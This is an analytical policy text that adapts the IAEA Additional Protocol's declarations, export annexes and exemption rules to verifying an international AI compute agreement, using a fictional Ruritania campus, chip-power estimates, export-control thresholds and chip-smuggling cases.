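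In an AI agreement, "functionally related" should include sharing a campus's power, cooling or network. The IAEA doesn't require states to declare ordinary off-site utilities, such as electrical substations. An AI agreement should require states to declare them, because a substation's records show how much power a campus uses. A new power line from the same substation to a nearby warehouse would also be a good reason to ask about the warehouse.

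### A sample declaration

Suppose Ruritania has an AI campus called Millbrook. Its computing halls contain Nvidia GB200 racks, each with 72 accelerators that are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The site declaration might look like this:

| Building | Size | Use and contents |
|---|---|---|
| M-1 | Two floors, 9,000 m² | Computing hall with 250 GB200 racks (18,000 accelerators), all used by the owner |
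| M-2 | Two floors, 9,000 m² | Computing hall with 250 GB200 racks. Three tenants use 9,000, 6,000 and 3,000 accelerators |
| M-3 | One floor, 4,000 m² | General-purpose hall. Ordinary servers drawing 5 megawatts (MW); no accelerators |
| M-4 | One floor, 500 m² | Network building. Two internet connections and a private fiber link to the Eastport campus, 280 km away |
| M-5 | 3,000 m² outdoors | Substation with a 100 MW grid connection and space for another transformer |
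| M-6 | One floor, 2,500 m² | Power house with 40 MW of gas turbines |
| M-7 | One floor, 6,000 m² | Cooling plant for all three halls |
| M-8 | One floor, 1,200 m² | Warehouse for spare parts, including 300 accelerators |
| M-9 | Two floors, 1,500 m² | Offices, cafeteria and security control room (managed access) |
| G-1, G-2 | – | Security gates |

A scaled map would show the buildings, the boundary, and the routes of power lines and fiber cables. The entry for each hall or warehouse would refer to the chip inventory, which would list serial numbers. Space for another transformer could point to an expansion, like the spare turbine space at Ruritania's power plant.

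### Checking the chips against the power

Inspectors could use Millbrook's electricity use to check its chip count:

*accelerators ≈ facility power ÷ (overhead factor × power per accelerator)*

The overhead factor is the campus's total power use divided by the power that reaches its computers. The rest of the power goes mostly to cooling and electrical losses. A factor of 1.2 is a reasonable assumption for a modern AI campus, with a range of 1.1 to 1.3.

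A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator including its share of the rack's other equipment. Storage and network equipment outside the rack might raise this to 1.8 kilowatts, with a range of 1.7 to 1.9.

Millbrook's 36,000 installed accelerators should draw about 65 MW at 1.8 kilowatts each. The ordinary servers add 5 MW, and the overhead factor brings the total to about 84 MW. The total is 73 MW with the lowest assumptions and 95 MW with the highest.

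Suppose Millbrook draws 80 MW from the grid at full load. That looks normal, but its turbines are supplying another 30 MW, for a total of 110 MW. The unexplained 26 MW could run about 12,000 undeclared accelerators, or about 6,000 under the assumptions most favorable to the operator. Without the entry for the power house, inspectors might have checked only the grid meter and missed the problem.

A normal power reading is weaker evidence. If Millbrook drew 95 MW in total, its declaration could be accurate, but an unusually efficient campus could also run nearly 12,000 undeclared accelerators on the same power. At 40 percent of full speed, those accelerators could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about a day.

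Separate meters on the accelerator halls would remove most of the uncertainty about cooling, leaving an error of about 2,000 accelerators in either direction. The operator could still idle some declared chips while running hidden ones, so inspectors would also need to know how busy the declared chips were. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, so operators might accept meters more readily than other forms of monitoring.

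### A real campus: Colossus 2

The same calculation can give a rough chip count for Colossus 2, xAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, once its power capacity is known. If the campus could draw 950 MW, for example, and all of that power served GB200 racks and their cooling, it could support about 440,000 accelerators. The ranges for overhead and server power give 380,000 to 510,000, or roughly 15 percent either way.

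The true uncertainty is larger, because a campus may have fewer chips than its power capacity allows and because chip types differ. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including storage and networking, the same campus could support about 570,000 H100s, which is more chips than in the GB200 case but only about half the computing capacity. An analyst who knew the power supply but not the chip type could be wrong by a factor of two about how much training the campus could do.

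A data center's power use also affects whether analysts can find it by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. The M-2 hall, which uses nearly 40 MW with its cooling, would probably be visible anywhere. A 5 MW hall might not be, and on a large campus its power use would fall within the margin of error.

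### Halls with several tenants

Ruritania's government would need to declare M-2 even though three companies use it. Under the IAEA's approach, the building is part of the site no matter who owns or rents it. The entry should also name the tenants and give each one's share, because a single developer could rent chips from all three and use them together.

Cloud computing makes it harder to declare who uses a campus, since customers can rent accelerators by the hour. A list of customers would be out of date by the time the government submitted it. It would be more practical to declare long-term tenants and require the operator to keep records of large short-term rentals for inspectors. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would have computing providers check their customers' identities.

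A data center's declaration should cover more than the rooms with accelerators, because a hidden cluster in the next room could use the same power and cooling. A landlord might prefer to declare only the accelerator rooms. The IAEA allows something similar where nuclear material has a non-nuclear use, such as radiation shielding in a hospital, and the declared site can be a single room.

### Campuses joined by fiber

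Millbrook's private link to Eastport might let both campuses work on one training run. *Article II* of the MIRI draft's web version covers such cases. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together.

A single modern fiber connection can exceed that limit, so Millbrook and Eastport would count as one cluster. Many pairs of data centers that only exchange customers' files would too. The definition would cover joint training, but inspectors couldn't use it to tell which pairs to worry about.

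The campuses could remain separate sites, and each declaration would list the link's capacity, purpose and other end. If Eastport's declaration omitted the link, inspectors would have a reason to ask about it. If Eastport were in another country, that country's declaration would be a check that Ruritania didn't control.

An agreement could also limit the link itself. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but very little bandwidth to the outside. These groups could still answer users' questions, which requires sending small amounts of text, but could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for training. Inspectors could visit M-4 to check that nobody had added cables.

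### General-purpose halls refitted with accelerators

The ordinary servers in M-3 draw 5 MW. If the operator replaced them with GB200 racks, the same power could run about 2,800 accelerators, and the electricity bill would hardly change. Those accelerators could reach 10^24 operations in about four days.

A visit would be more useful than a meter for detecting a refit. A GB200 rack needs liquid cooling and uses many times as much power as a typical server rack, so inspectors would probably notice new pipes and heavier cables. Annual reports would reveal the refit too late, so an AI agreement should require notice before the work starts.

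General-purpose halls should therefore be open to inspection even when the state reports no accelerators in them. Baker and colleagues also suggest adapting the IAEA's checks of plant designs so that inspectors can confirm a data center has no hidden rooms.

### What could managed access hide?

Millbrook's operator would have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. Inspectors don't need to read code, customer data or model weights to count chips, so the operator could turn off screens and keep them away from its software. It could also cover labels that identify customers, provided the confidential declaration named those customers.

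The security control room in M-9 is a harder case. A visit could reveal camera positions and alarm procedures, but a locked room could contain a small cluster. Servers with sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside declared facilities, draw about 20 kilowatts. If inspectors could confirm that the room's only power supply carried 5 kilowatts, they could rule out a cluster of that size without going in.

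In the computing halls, the operator could cover the cables between racks to protect its network design. Inspectors could still count the racks and open a few chosen at random to check the chips. If the operator covered whole racks and refused to open any, inspectors could not tell accelerators from ordinary servers, and the visit would not verify the declaration.

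## Which equipment and exports would be listed?

The accelerators at Millbrook were probably made in another country, and that country's export reports could reveal any that Ruritania left out of its declaration. The Additional Protocol has two lists of what states must report about nuclear equipment, Annex I for manufacturing and Annex II for exports.

An AI agreement would need its own lists of chips, memory, networking equipment and chipmaking machines. The similar lists that governments already use to restrict exports are a useful starting point, but a list for reporting sales should be broader than one for prohibiting them.

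### What the two annexes cover

*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) lists all 15 activities in Annex I. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Activities a state must declare |
|---|---|
| Enrichment | Making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges; making diffusion barriers, laser systems, electromagnetic separators, chemical extraction columns, separation nozzles or uranium plasma systems |
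| Reactors | Making zirconium tubes, heavy water or deuterium, nuclear-grade graphite, or control rods |
| Used fuel | Making transport flasks, fuel-chopping machines, or tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction; building hot cells |

Under Article 2.a.(iv), the state gives the location and "scale of operations" of each activity. For the scale, the IAEA accepts either a plant's output or its approximate capacity and how much of that capacity was in use. The scale includes production for export.

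Annex II covers seven categories, from reactors to uranium conversion plants, and its definitions fill 42 pages. For each export, the state reports the item's identity and quantity, the export date, and the place of intended use. The identity can include dimensions, the manufacturer's name and serial numbers.

Besides helping analysts match shipments, these reports give the IAEA information it would not otherwise have about states without a Protocol that buy from states with one. Goodman and Stern add that analysts have used export dates to work out when certain activities began or ended, and that some of these timelines contradicted other information the IAEA had received.

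### Definitions that a laboratory can check

Most graphite is useless in a reactor because impurities such as boron absorb neutrons. The Protocol therefore defines nuclear-grade graphite as graphite purer than 5 parts per million boron equivalent and denser than 1.50 grams per cubic centimeter. "Boron equivalent" is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined. A laboratory can test a sample against both figures without knowing what the buyer wants it for.

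Other definitions also use numerical thresholds. Heavy water is listed if it has more than one deuterium atom for every 5,000 hydrogen atoms, which is slightly more than in ordinary water. A hot cell is listed if it has a volume of at least 6 cubic meters and shielding equivalent to half a meter of dense concrete.

Much of Annex II covers items only if they were "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew 2022) gives the example of reactor pressure vessels. A metal vessel is on the list only if its maker designed it to hold a reactor core. This wording keeps ordinary tanks off the list, but somebody has to judge the maker's purpose. In January 1997, Belgium proposed limiting all export reports to especially designed or prepared items. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States objected that this test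 would depend on the exporting country's motives or beliefs, and preferred technical parameters.

A test of purpose would be even weaker for chips, because a company can sell the same processor for weather forecasting, graphics or AI. An AI list should use measurable properties, such as a chip's speed.

### Idle factories and closed mines

A state doesn't have to declare that it could make an Annex I item if it isn't making any. When a factory stops production, the state reports this once and then leaves the factory out of its declarations until production resumes.

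Article 2.a.(v), on uranium mines, is stricter. The state reports the location, status and capacity of every uranium mine and of every plant that concentrates uranium or thorium, whether or not it is operating. It also reports the country's total output. Ruritania's list includes a temporarily closed mine with a capacity of 40 tonnes a year and a phosphate plant that can recover one tonne of uranium as a by-product. Its operating plants can concentrate 391 tonnes of uranium a year, but the country produced 250. The IAEA can ask for the output of any single mine or plant to find the spare capacity.

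An AI agreement should treat chip factories as the Additional Protocol treats uranium mines. Advanced factories use largely the same machines for phone processors and accelerators, so a factory that makes no accelerators this year could start next year. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. A factory that switched 1,000 wafers a month from phone processors could make about 60,000 such chips a month, minus the faulty ones. The state should therefore declare the status and wafer capacity of each factory, whatever the factory currently makes, and the total national output of accelerators.

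### A graphite maker with few nuclear customers

Ruritania's Annex I declaration includes Specialty Metals Co., which can make about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and was running at about 60 percent of capacity. All but about 10 tonnes of its output went to non-nuclear uses, but Ruritania still declares the whole operation because the graphite meets the definition.

In 1997, delegates left unclear whether states would have to declare heavy water and graphite produced for non-reactor uses. An earlier draft of Annex I covered these materials only "for nuclear reactor use". Committee 24 removed the phrase, but similar words remained in the Annex II definitions that the draft referred to. Australia said it understood that the IAEA would ask about production for all purposes. Germany replied that leaving some details vague could help reach consensus. The IAEA's sample entry follows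 Australia's reading.

The Australian reading makes checking easier. If Ruritania reported only the 10 tonnes, analysts would not know that the company could supply a reactor program by diverting graphite from other customers. With the full entry, they could ask for an explanation if nuclear sales rose to 300 tonnes but the ten-year plan included no reactor that used graphite.

### What did governments dispute in 1996 and 1997?

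The IAEA staff wanted states to report maintenance as well as manufacture and assembly. They argued that a country using sensitive equipment might not make it but would certainly have someone maintain it. Maintenance of an electromagnetic separator can also yield a significant amount of enriched uranium. Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain wanted to delete the word "maintenance", and the final text does not require states to report it. Where an entry covers both manufacture and assembly, the state can choose which to report at each location.

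An AI agreement should list maintenance of chipmaking machines. The most advanced machines need regular service and spare parts from their makers, so a secret chip factory would probably depend on visiting engineers or smuggled components. Service records would continue to show where the machines were long after their export was reported.

Materials with both nuclear and ordinary uses caused the longest argument. The staff's draft list included beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of some nuclear weapons. The staff wanted tritium reported because its existence showed that there was nuclear material somewhere. Japan replied that a country could not build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, which safeguards were already meant to prevent. The committee left out all three materials, but its chairman encouraged states to report them voluntarily.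 In the sample declaration, Ruritania voluntarily reports beryllium.

Governments also disagreed about how much production data to give. Brazil wanted to withhold output and capacity as sensitive information, and Belgium would have reported capacity but not output. The United States wanted enough detail to reveal a large gap between capacity and output, which might indicate undeclared work. Germany said that rough estimates would be enough to show such a gap. The compromise was the phrase "scale of operations," which the committee never defined.

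Under the first drafts, states would report export license approvals, plus actual exports and imports where they had the figures. China pointed out that an approved sale might never take place. Several governments opposed any reporting of imports, while Austria wanted importers to say where and how they would use the goods. In the end, exporters had to report every shipment, and importers had to confirm one only if the IAEA asked. The exporter does not have to tell the importing government about the shipment, so that government may not know about it when the IAEA asks.

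The staff also said that information on refused licenses would be useful, but the final text does not require it. Such information could be especially valuable for AI chips, because a buyer that one country has turned down may try another. Inspectors who knew about the refusal could look for the same buyer or address in later export reports.

### Why has nobody updated the annexes?

The negotiators expected both lists to go out of date, so Article 16 makes them easier to change than the rest of the Protocol. The Board can amend either list on the advice of an expert working group that any IAEA member can join. An amendment takes effect after four months for every state with a Protocol, and no state has to ratify it. Some governments had wanted a vote by the IAEA's full membership or the consent of each state, but others thought this would be too slow.

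The Board had never used this procedure by July 2023, when Goodman and Stern reported that nobody had made a formal proposal. A committee considered the idea between 2005 and 2007, but it could not agree on a recommendation on any subject. According to Mayhew, many saw its work as political rather than technical. Goodman and Stern write that after so many years, governments have come to see the simplified procedure as a significant hurdle.

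The drafters copied Annex II from the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has since changed many times. Goodman and Stern date the copied version to April 1994, while Rosenthal and colleagues date it to October 1995. By 2019 the NSG had reached the fourteenth revision of its guidelines, having added items, changed the scope of others and extended its controls to related software and technical information.

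*The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) describes 12 technologies that the annexes miss or cover poorly. Annex II lists much of the equipment for electromagnetic separation, Iraq's main enrichment method, but not the systems that make the uranium compound used in it. The entry on coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed, so exporters could report too many pumps or too few. Mayhew also suggests that some entries may no longer be useful. For example, nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain, and experts might decide to stop asking for reports on it.

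An AI list would go out of date much faster, since chip companies release new designs every year or two. The agreement could require its technical body to review the list every six months and make the body's changes take effect automatically unless a set number of states objected. Updates would then not have to wait for governments to agree. Governments would give up some control, so the automatic procedure should apply only to reporting.

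### How fast is a chip?

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length*

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so TPP is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each value. Many chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same score for both. The speed must exclude the gain from skipping zeros, which companies often include in advertised figures.

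Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, can do 148 trillion:

*H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

*H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370*

The United States set its main threshold at 4,800 in October 2023 and kept that threshold when it changed its licensing policy in January 2026. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold, and the H20 scores about half.

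The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 exceeds the limit if its density is 5.92 or more. The density limit prevents a company from avoiding the main threshold by selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one. The H100 and the H20 each have an area of about 814 square millimeters, so the H100's density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9.

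### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of two restricted chips and sold the new versions in China.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Effect of the US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
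| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 connection limit; restricted in October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Below the 2022 connection limit; restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits; license required from April 2025 |

The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the original A100 and H100. When the United States dropped the connection test in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fast connections but far less computing power. A lower tier of the 2023 rule began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 for chips of the H20's density, and the H20's TPP was about 1 percent below that threshold.

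The H20 is also much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP, because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions. The H20 reads data from memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licenses to export the H20 and chips that matched its memory or connection speeds.

In January 2026, the United States changed its policy again and agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That includes the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. A reporting list tied to US export policy would have changed with each of these decisions, even though the chips' capabilities had not.

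### Should a reporting list match an export-control list?

The NSG's Trigger List and Annex II began with nearly the same items, but they have different purposes. Suppliers may export a Trigger List item only if the nuclear material used or produced in it will be under safeguards. *Export controls* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that the export "triggers" this condition. Annex II, which does not stop any sale, is meant to give the IAEA a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities, as Mayhew points out.

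Governments have to balance security against lost sales when they set an export-control threshold, so they tend to set it fairly high. Companies also have a strong reason to design products just below it. Under a reporting requirement, a company has some paperwork to do but loses no customers, so the threshold can be much lower and companies have less reason to avoid it.

If an AI agreement used the US threshold of 4,800 TPP for reporting, exporters would not have to report H20s. Yet 100,000 H20s have about the same combined TPP as 15,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, those H20s could do 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about two days. A reporting threshold of 1,000 TPP would cover the H20 and some slower versions of it.

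A long list has drawbacks. Exporters would reveal more about their customers, and analysts would have to sort through many harmless sales. Governments might also fear that a reporting list would later become a list of prohibited exports. Mayhew warns that experts who update the annexes will face the same misunderstanding. The agreement could reduce this fear by stating that listing an item does not restrict its trade and by requiring a separate decision for any restriction.

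### A possible list for AI hardware

The table sketches what an AI version of the annexes could cover. States would declare the factories that make each item and report exports of it. The memory threshold comes from US export rules, and the lithography definition is similar to the one in those rules. The other two thresholds are illustrative.

| Item | Measurable definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
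| Accelerators, and servers that contain them | TPP of 1,000 or more | H20 (2,368) |
| High-bandwidth memory | More than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter | HBM3, a type used in the H100 (about 7) |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers | Light with a wavelength below 193 nanometers, or 193-nanometer light and features of 45 nanometers or less | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines (13.5 nanometers) |
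| Large network switches | Total capacity of 25 terabits a second or more | Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip (51.2) |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor. It is useful to inspectors because each type of accelerator needs a fixed number of stacks. An H100 has five. If a country imported 600,000 stacks and declared that it had made 90,000 H100s, those would account for 450,000 stacks. The remaining 150,000 stacks would be enough for 30,000 more H100s, so inspectors could ask to see those stacks in storage.

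The lithography entry needs two parts because chipmakers can make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

*smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer, uses 193-nanometer light and has an aperture of 1.35. Its limit is about 36 nanometers, so it would be listed. An older dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 has a limit of about 52 nanometers, so it would not be listed. Chipmakers can produce much finer patterns with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, as the Chinese company SMIC has done.

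Network switches are the closest match to Ruritania's graphite. Large AI clusters and ordinary cloud data centers both need them, so a list of every buyer would contain many innocent ones. Instead, manufacturers could report their total output, and exporters could report only large shipments. Analysts could then look for places that had declared very few accelerators but bought enough switches to connect thousands.

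The accelerator threshold would also cover many graphics cards for video games. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above even the US threshold. Manufacturers could report the number of cards they made and exporters could report bulk shipments, without naming individual players. The agreement would need separate rules for chips it exempted because of their use.

### Chip smuggling and the place of intended use

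AI chip smugglers have shown how easily an export report can give the wrong place of intended use. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use their equipment. The government said the servers, which might have contained Nvidia chips, were worth about $390 million. They had gone on to Malaysia, and officials did not know whether that was their final destination. The suppliers could have reported the wrong place in good faith.

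In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors said the smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and falsified shipping documents. At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, which could do 10^24 operations in about six days.

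The Protocol's import check would be too slow for such cases. If a company exported chips on 1 January, its government would not have to report them until 30 May. Even if the IAEA asked the importing state about them that day, the reply would not be due until 29 July. By then the chips could have been in a third country for six months. An AI agreement could instead require 14 days' notice of transfers, as the MIRI draft does, and also require the importer to confirm every delivery.

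A faster confirmation would still show only that the chips had arrived. Inspectors would also need to know where the owner had installed them and whether they were still there. The importing state could enter their serial numbers in its chip inventory within, say, 30 days and report any later move. Inspectors could then look for the numbers listed in the exporter's report and ask about any chip that was in no inventory after the deadline. They should read the numbers electronically from a sample of chips, since smugglers can change a label.

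Chips could also provide evidence of their own location. A trusted server would send a message that only a particular chip could answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometers away. A fast reply to a server in Singapore could show that a chip was not in Shanghai, but not that it was in Singapore rather than across the border in Malaysia. A slow network could also make a chip seem farther away than it was, so a late reply would be a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

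These measures would make a false address harder to maintain, because smugglers would need a fake data center or false inventory entries, and inspectors could visit the address. None of the measures would catch every smuggler, especially if officials in the importing country were helping.

### Pax Silica

Some of the countries that could supply export reports are already working together on AI supply chains. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, an initiative the Trump administration launched in 2025. According to Anews, the partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to set up working groups on subjects including supply chains and security.

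The declaration is closer in purpose to the Trigger List than to Annex II. It refers to technologies whose theft or illicit transfer "would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" on hostile actors, according to The National. The signatories want to keep such technologies away from rivals, whereas under an AI agreement exporters would report sales so that an international body could check them. Press accounts of the declaration mention no duty to report exports. But the signatories will need to agree on which technologies to protect, and their definitions could also be useful for a reporting list.

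South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes many chipmaking machines, so the signatories could already track important parts of the supply chain. Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, were not among the ten signatories, although Anews cites a Financial Times report that the Netherlands was expected to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

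Even with all these members, the group could not track accelerators that China makes and uses at home, because they never cross a border. Inspectors would need China to declare its chip factories and their output, as states do for uranium mines under Article 2.a.(v).

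## How would exempted and retired chips be accounted for?

A chip's owner may want to remove it from a state's inventory because it has broken or because it is used for something other than AI, such as weather forecasting. If an AI agreement allowed such removals too freely, a government could hide an AI cluster by declaring it a weather center or reporting its chips as scrapped.

The IAEA has long handled similar requests for nuclear material. It can exempt material from full safeguards when the quantity is small or the use is non-nuclear, and it can terminate safeguards, mainly when nobody can practicably recover the material. The Additional Protocol leaves these rules in place but requires states to keep reporting on much of the material.

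### How nuclear material leaves full safeguards

Under INFCIRC/153, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), safeguards end when the IAEA determines that material has been consumed, is too diluted to matter, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". If a state wants to put uranium into alloys or ceramics, it agrees with the IAEA on when safeguards can end. If a state decides that recovering material from residues isn't worthwhile for now, safeguards do not end automatically, and the state and the IAEA discuss what measures to apply.

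Exempted material is usually still recoverable. A state can ask for an exemption for gram quantities in measuring instruments, or for recoverable material in non-nuclear work. It can also exempt small amounts for any purpose, up to national limits:

- one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium that is more than 0.5 percent uranium-235
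- 20 tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

Safeguards must apply again to exempted material if the state plans to store or process it together with safeguarded material. Under the Protocol, the IAEA also asks about exempted material so that it knows as much as practical about everything a state could use in nuclear work.

### Uranium for paint and ceramics

Article 2.a.(vi) covers uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. The state lists each place with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. It adds up smaller holdings of more than one tonne each and reports the total if that exceeds the same limits. Each entry has a code: N for nuclear use, NN for non-nuclear use, or ND for "not designated". Ruritania's first declaration includes these stocks of uranium:

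| Holder | Tonnes | Code | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwin Conversion Company | 184 | N | Conversion for enrichment |
| Heavy Metals, Inc. | 376 | NN | Ceramics |
| J. Roger Milling, Inc. | 58 | NN | Paint |
| Smaller holdings combined | 16 | NN | Ceramics |
| National strategic stockpile | 1,000 | ND | None yet |

The ceramics company has twice as much uranium as the conversion company, in the same chemical form. A few trucks could move it to the conversion company, so the IAEA needs to know about both stocks. Ruritania can stop reporting the ceramics company's uranium only when it reaches its "non-nuclear end-use form", such as the glaze on a finished plate.

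States also report large imports and exports for non-nuclear purposes, which analysts can compare with the stocks. In the sample forms, Heavy Metals imported 25 tonnes of thorium on 4 December 2001 for lamp mantles and filaments, but Ruritania's list of stocks for 31 December has no thorium entry for the company. The company may have turned all 25 tonnes into finished products in those 27 days, or the forms may be incomplete. If this were a real declaration, the IAEA could ask where the thorium went.

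### The exemption sum

Under Article 2.a.(vii), states report the quantities, uses and locations of exempted material. Plutonium and enriched uranium share the one-kilogram national limit, but a gram of weakly enriched uranium counts for much less than a gram of plutonium. Ruritania's entries add up as follows:

| Exempted material | Quantity | Weighting | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, in two places | 11 g | 1 | 11 g |
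| Uranium enriched to 40 percent | 35 g | 0.40 | 14 g |
| Uranium enriched to 2 percent | 60 g | 5 × 0.02² = 0.002 | 0.12 g |
| Total | | | 25.12 g |

Ruritania has therefore used about 2.5 percent of its allowance.

At 20 percent enrichment and above, the weighting equals the enrichment, so the sum counts the mass of uranium-235. Below 20 percent, the weighting is five times the square of the enrichment. The two formulas agree at 20 percent, but below that the weighting falls faster than the enrichment. The 60 grams at 2 percent contain 1.2 grams of uranium-235 but count as 0.12 grams, because a state would have to do far more enrichment to make bomb material from them than from uranium at 20 percent.

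Ruritania also has 12.5 tonnes of exempted depleted uranium at a foundry that makes radiation shielding. The 10-tonne limit does not apply because the uranium is recoverable material in non-nuclear use, but Ruritania must report it until the foundry has turned it into shielding. By the next update, 10.5 tonnes are left.

This rule requires a report only when a single location has more than the limit, so a state with 9 tonnes at each of five foundries would report none of it under this provision. The IAEA would know about the original exemptions but would not get yearly updates.

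### Iraq's six grams of plutonium

Iraq used exempted material in experiments at Tuwaitha, but it is less clear whether it separated plutonium from an exempted fuel element. A United Nations document on the fourth IAEA inspection, in 1991, describes plutonium that came from undeclared uranium, not exempted uranium. Iraq gave inspectors a list of undeclared material, which confirmed a secret program to make several kilograms of uranium oxide, irradiate it in a research reactor, and separate a few grams of plutonium.

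Another United Nations document puts the plutonium at about six grams, and the IAEA says its inspectors removed gram quantities from Iraq that year. That is less than a thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, but scientists could practice on it. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) writes that Iraq kept learning to separate plutonium even after uranium enrichment had become its priority. To get enough material for a bomb, Iraq's leaders ordered the diversion of highly enriched reactor fuel in August 1990, while that fuel was under full safeguards.

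South Korea is a clearer example of the misuse of exempted material, because its scientists used exempted depleted uranium to prepare for their secret laser experiment. A low national limit on exempted material can keep a country from building a bomb with it, but can't stop scientists from using it to learn a method. A limit on exempted AI chips would have the same weakness, because researchers can study training methods on small clusters.

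### Exempting accelerators

An AI agreement could copy both kinds of nuclear exemption. States could exempt a limited amount of computing capacity for any use. They could also exempt larger non-AI installations, as long as they declared each one.

The MIRI draft treaty allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities and sets no national limit on their total. A country could have 1,000 such clusters with 15 H100s each. If someone moved all 15,000 chips into one building, they could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in about two days. The draft prohibits combining chips this way or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring, and it calls on states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to be missing from the records once states register the larger clusters. A national limit would be a safeguard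 in case they are wrong.

The sum could weight each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), relative to an H100:

*exempted capacity = sum of (number of chips × TPP ÷ 15,824)*

This formula has no extra discount for slow chips, because a developer can mostly make up for low speed by using more chips. Weakly enriched uranium, by contrast, needs more enrichment before it is useful in a bomb.

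A ceiling of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be a reasonable starting point. Running at 40 percent of full speed, that many chips would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations. Extending that time to a year would require a ceiling of about 80, which many universities would find too low. No ceiling above zero would be completely safe, because exempted chips keep calculating for as long as they run, whereas the amount of exempted plutonium does not grow.

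### Testing the ceiling on Ruritania

Suppose Ruritania declares the following chips. The use codes follow the IAEA's, with "AI" and "non-AI" in place of "nuclear" and "non-nuclear".

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Code | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 H100s in 40 university chemistry clusters | 320 | Non-AI | Exempt |
| 3,000 driving computers at a car factory, each a tenth as fast as an H100 | 300 | Non-AI | Exempt |
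| 900 RTX 4090 gaming cards at a wholesaler | 301 | Non-AI | Exempt |
| 2,000 H100s at the weather service | 2,000 | Non-AI | Declared installation |
| 5,000 H100s in a government warehouse | 5,000 | Not designated | Full accounting |

The exempt chips add up to 921 H100-equivalents. If the wholesaler imports another 600 gaming cards, the total rises to 1,122, and Ruritania would have to bring some exempt chips back under full accounting, such as those in 16 of the university clusters.

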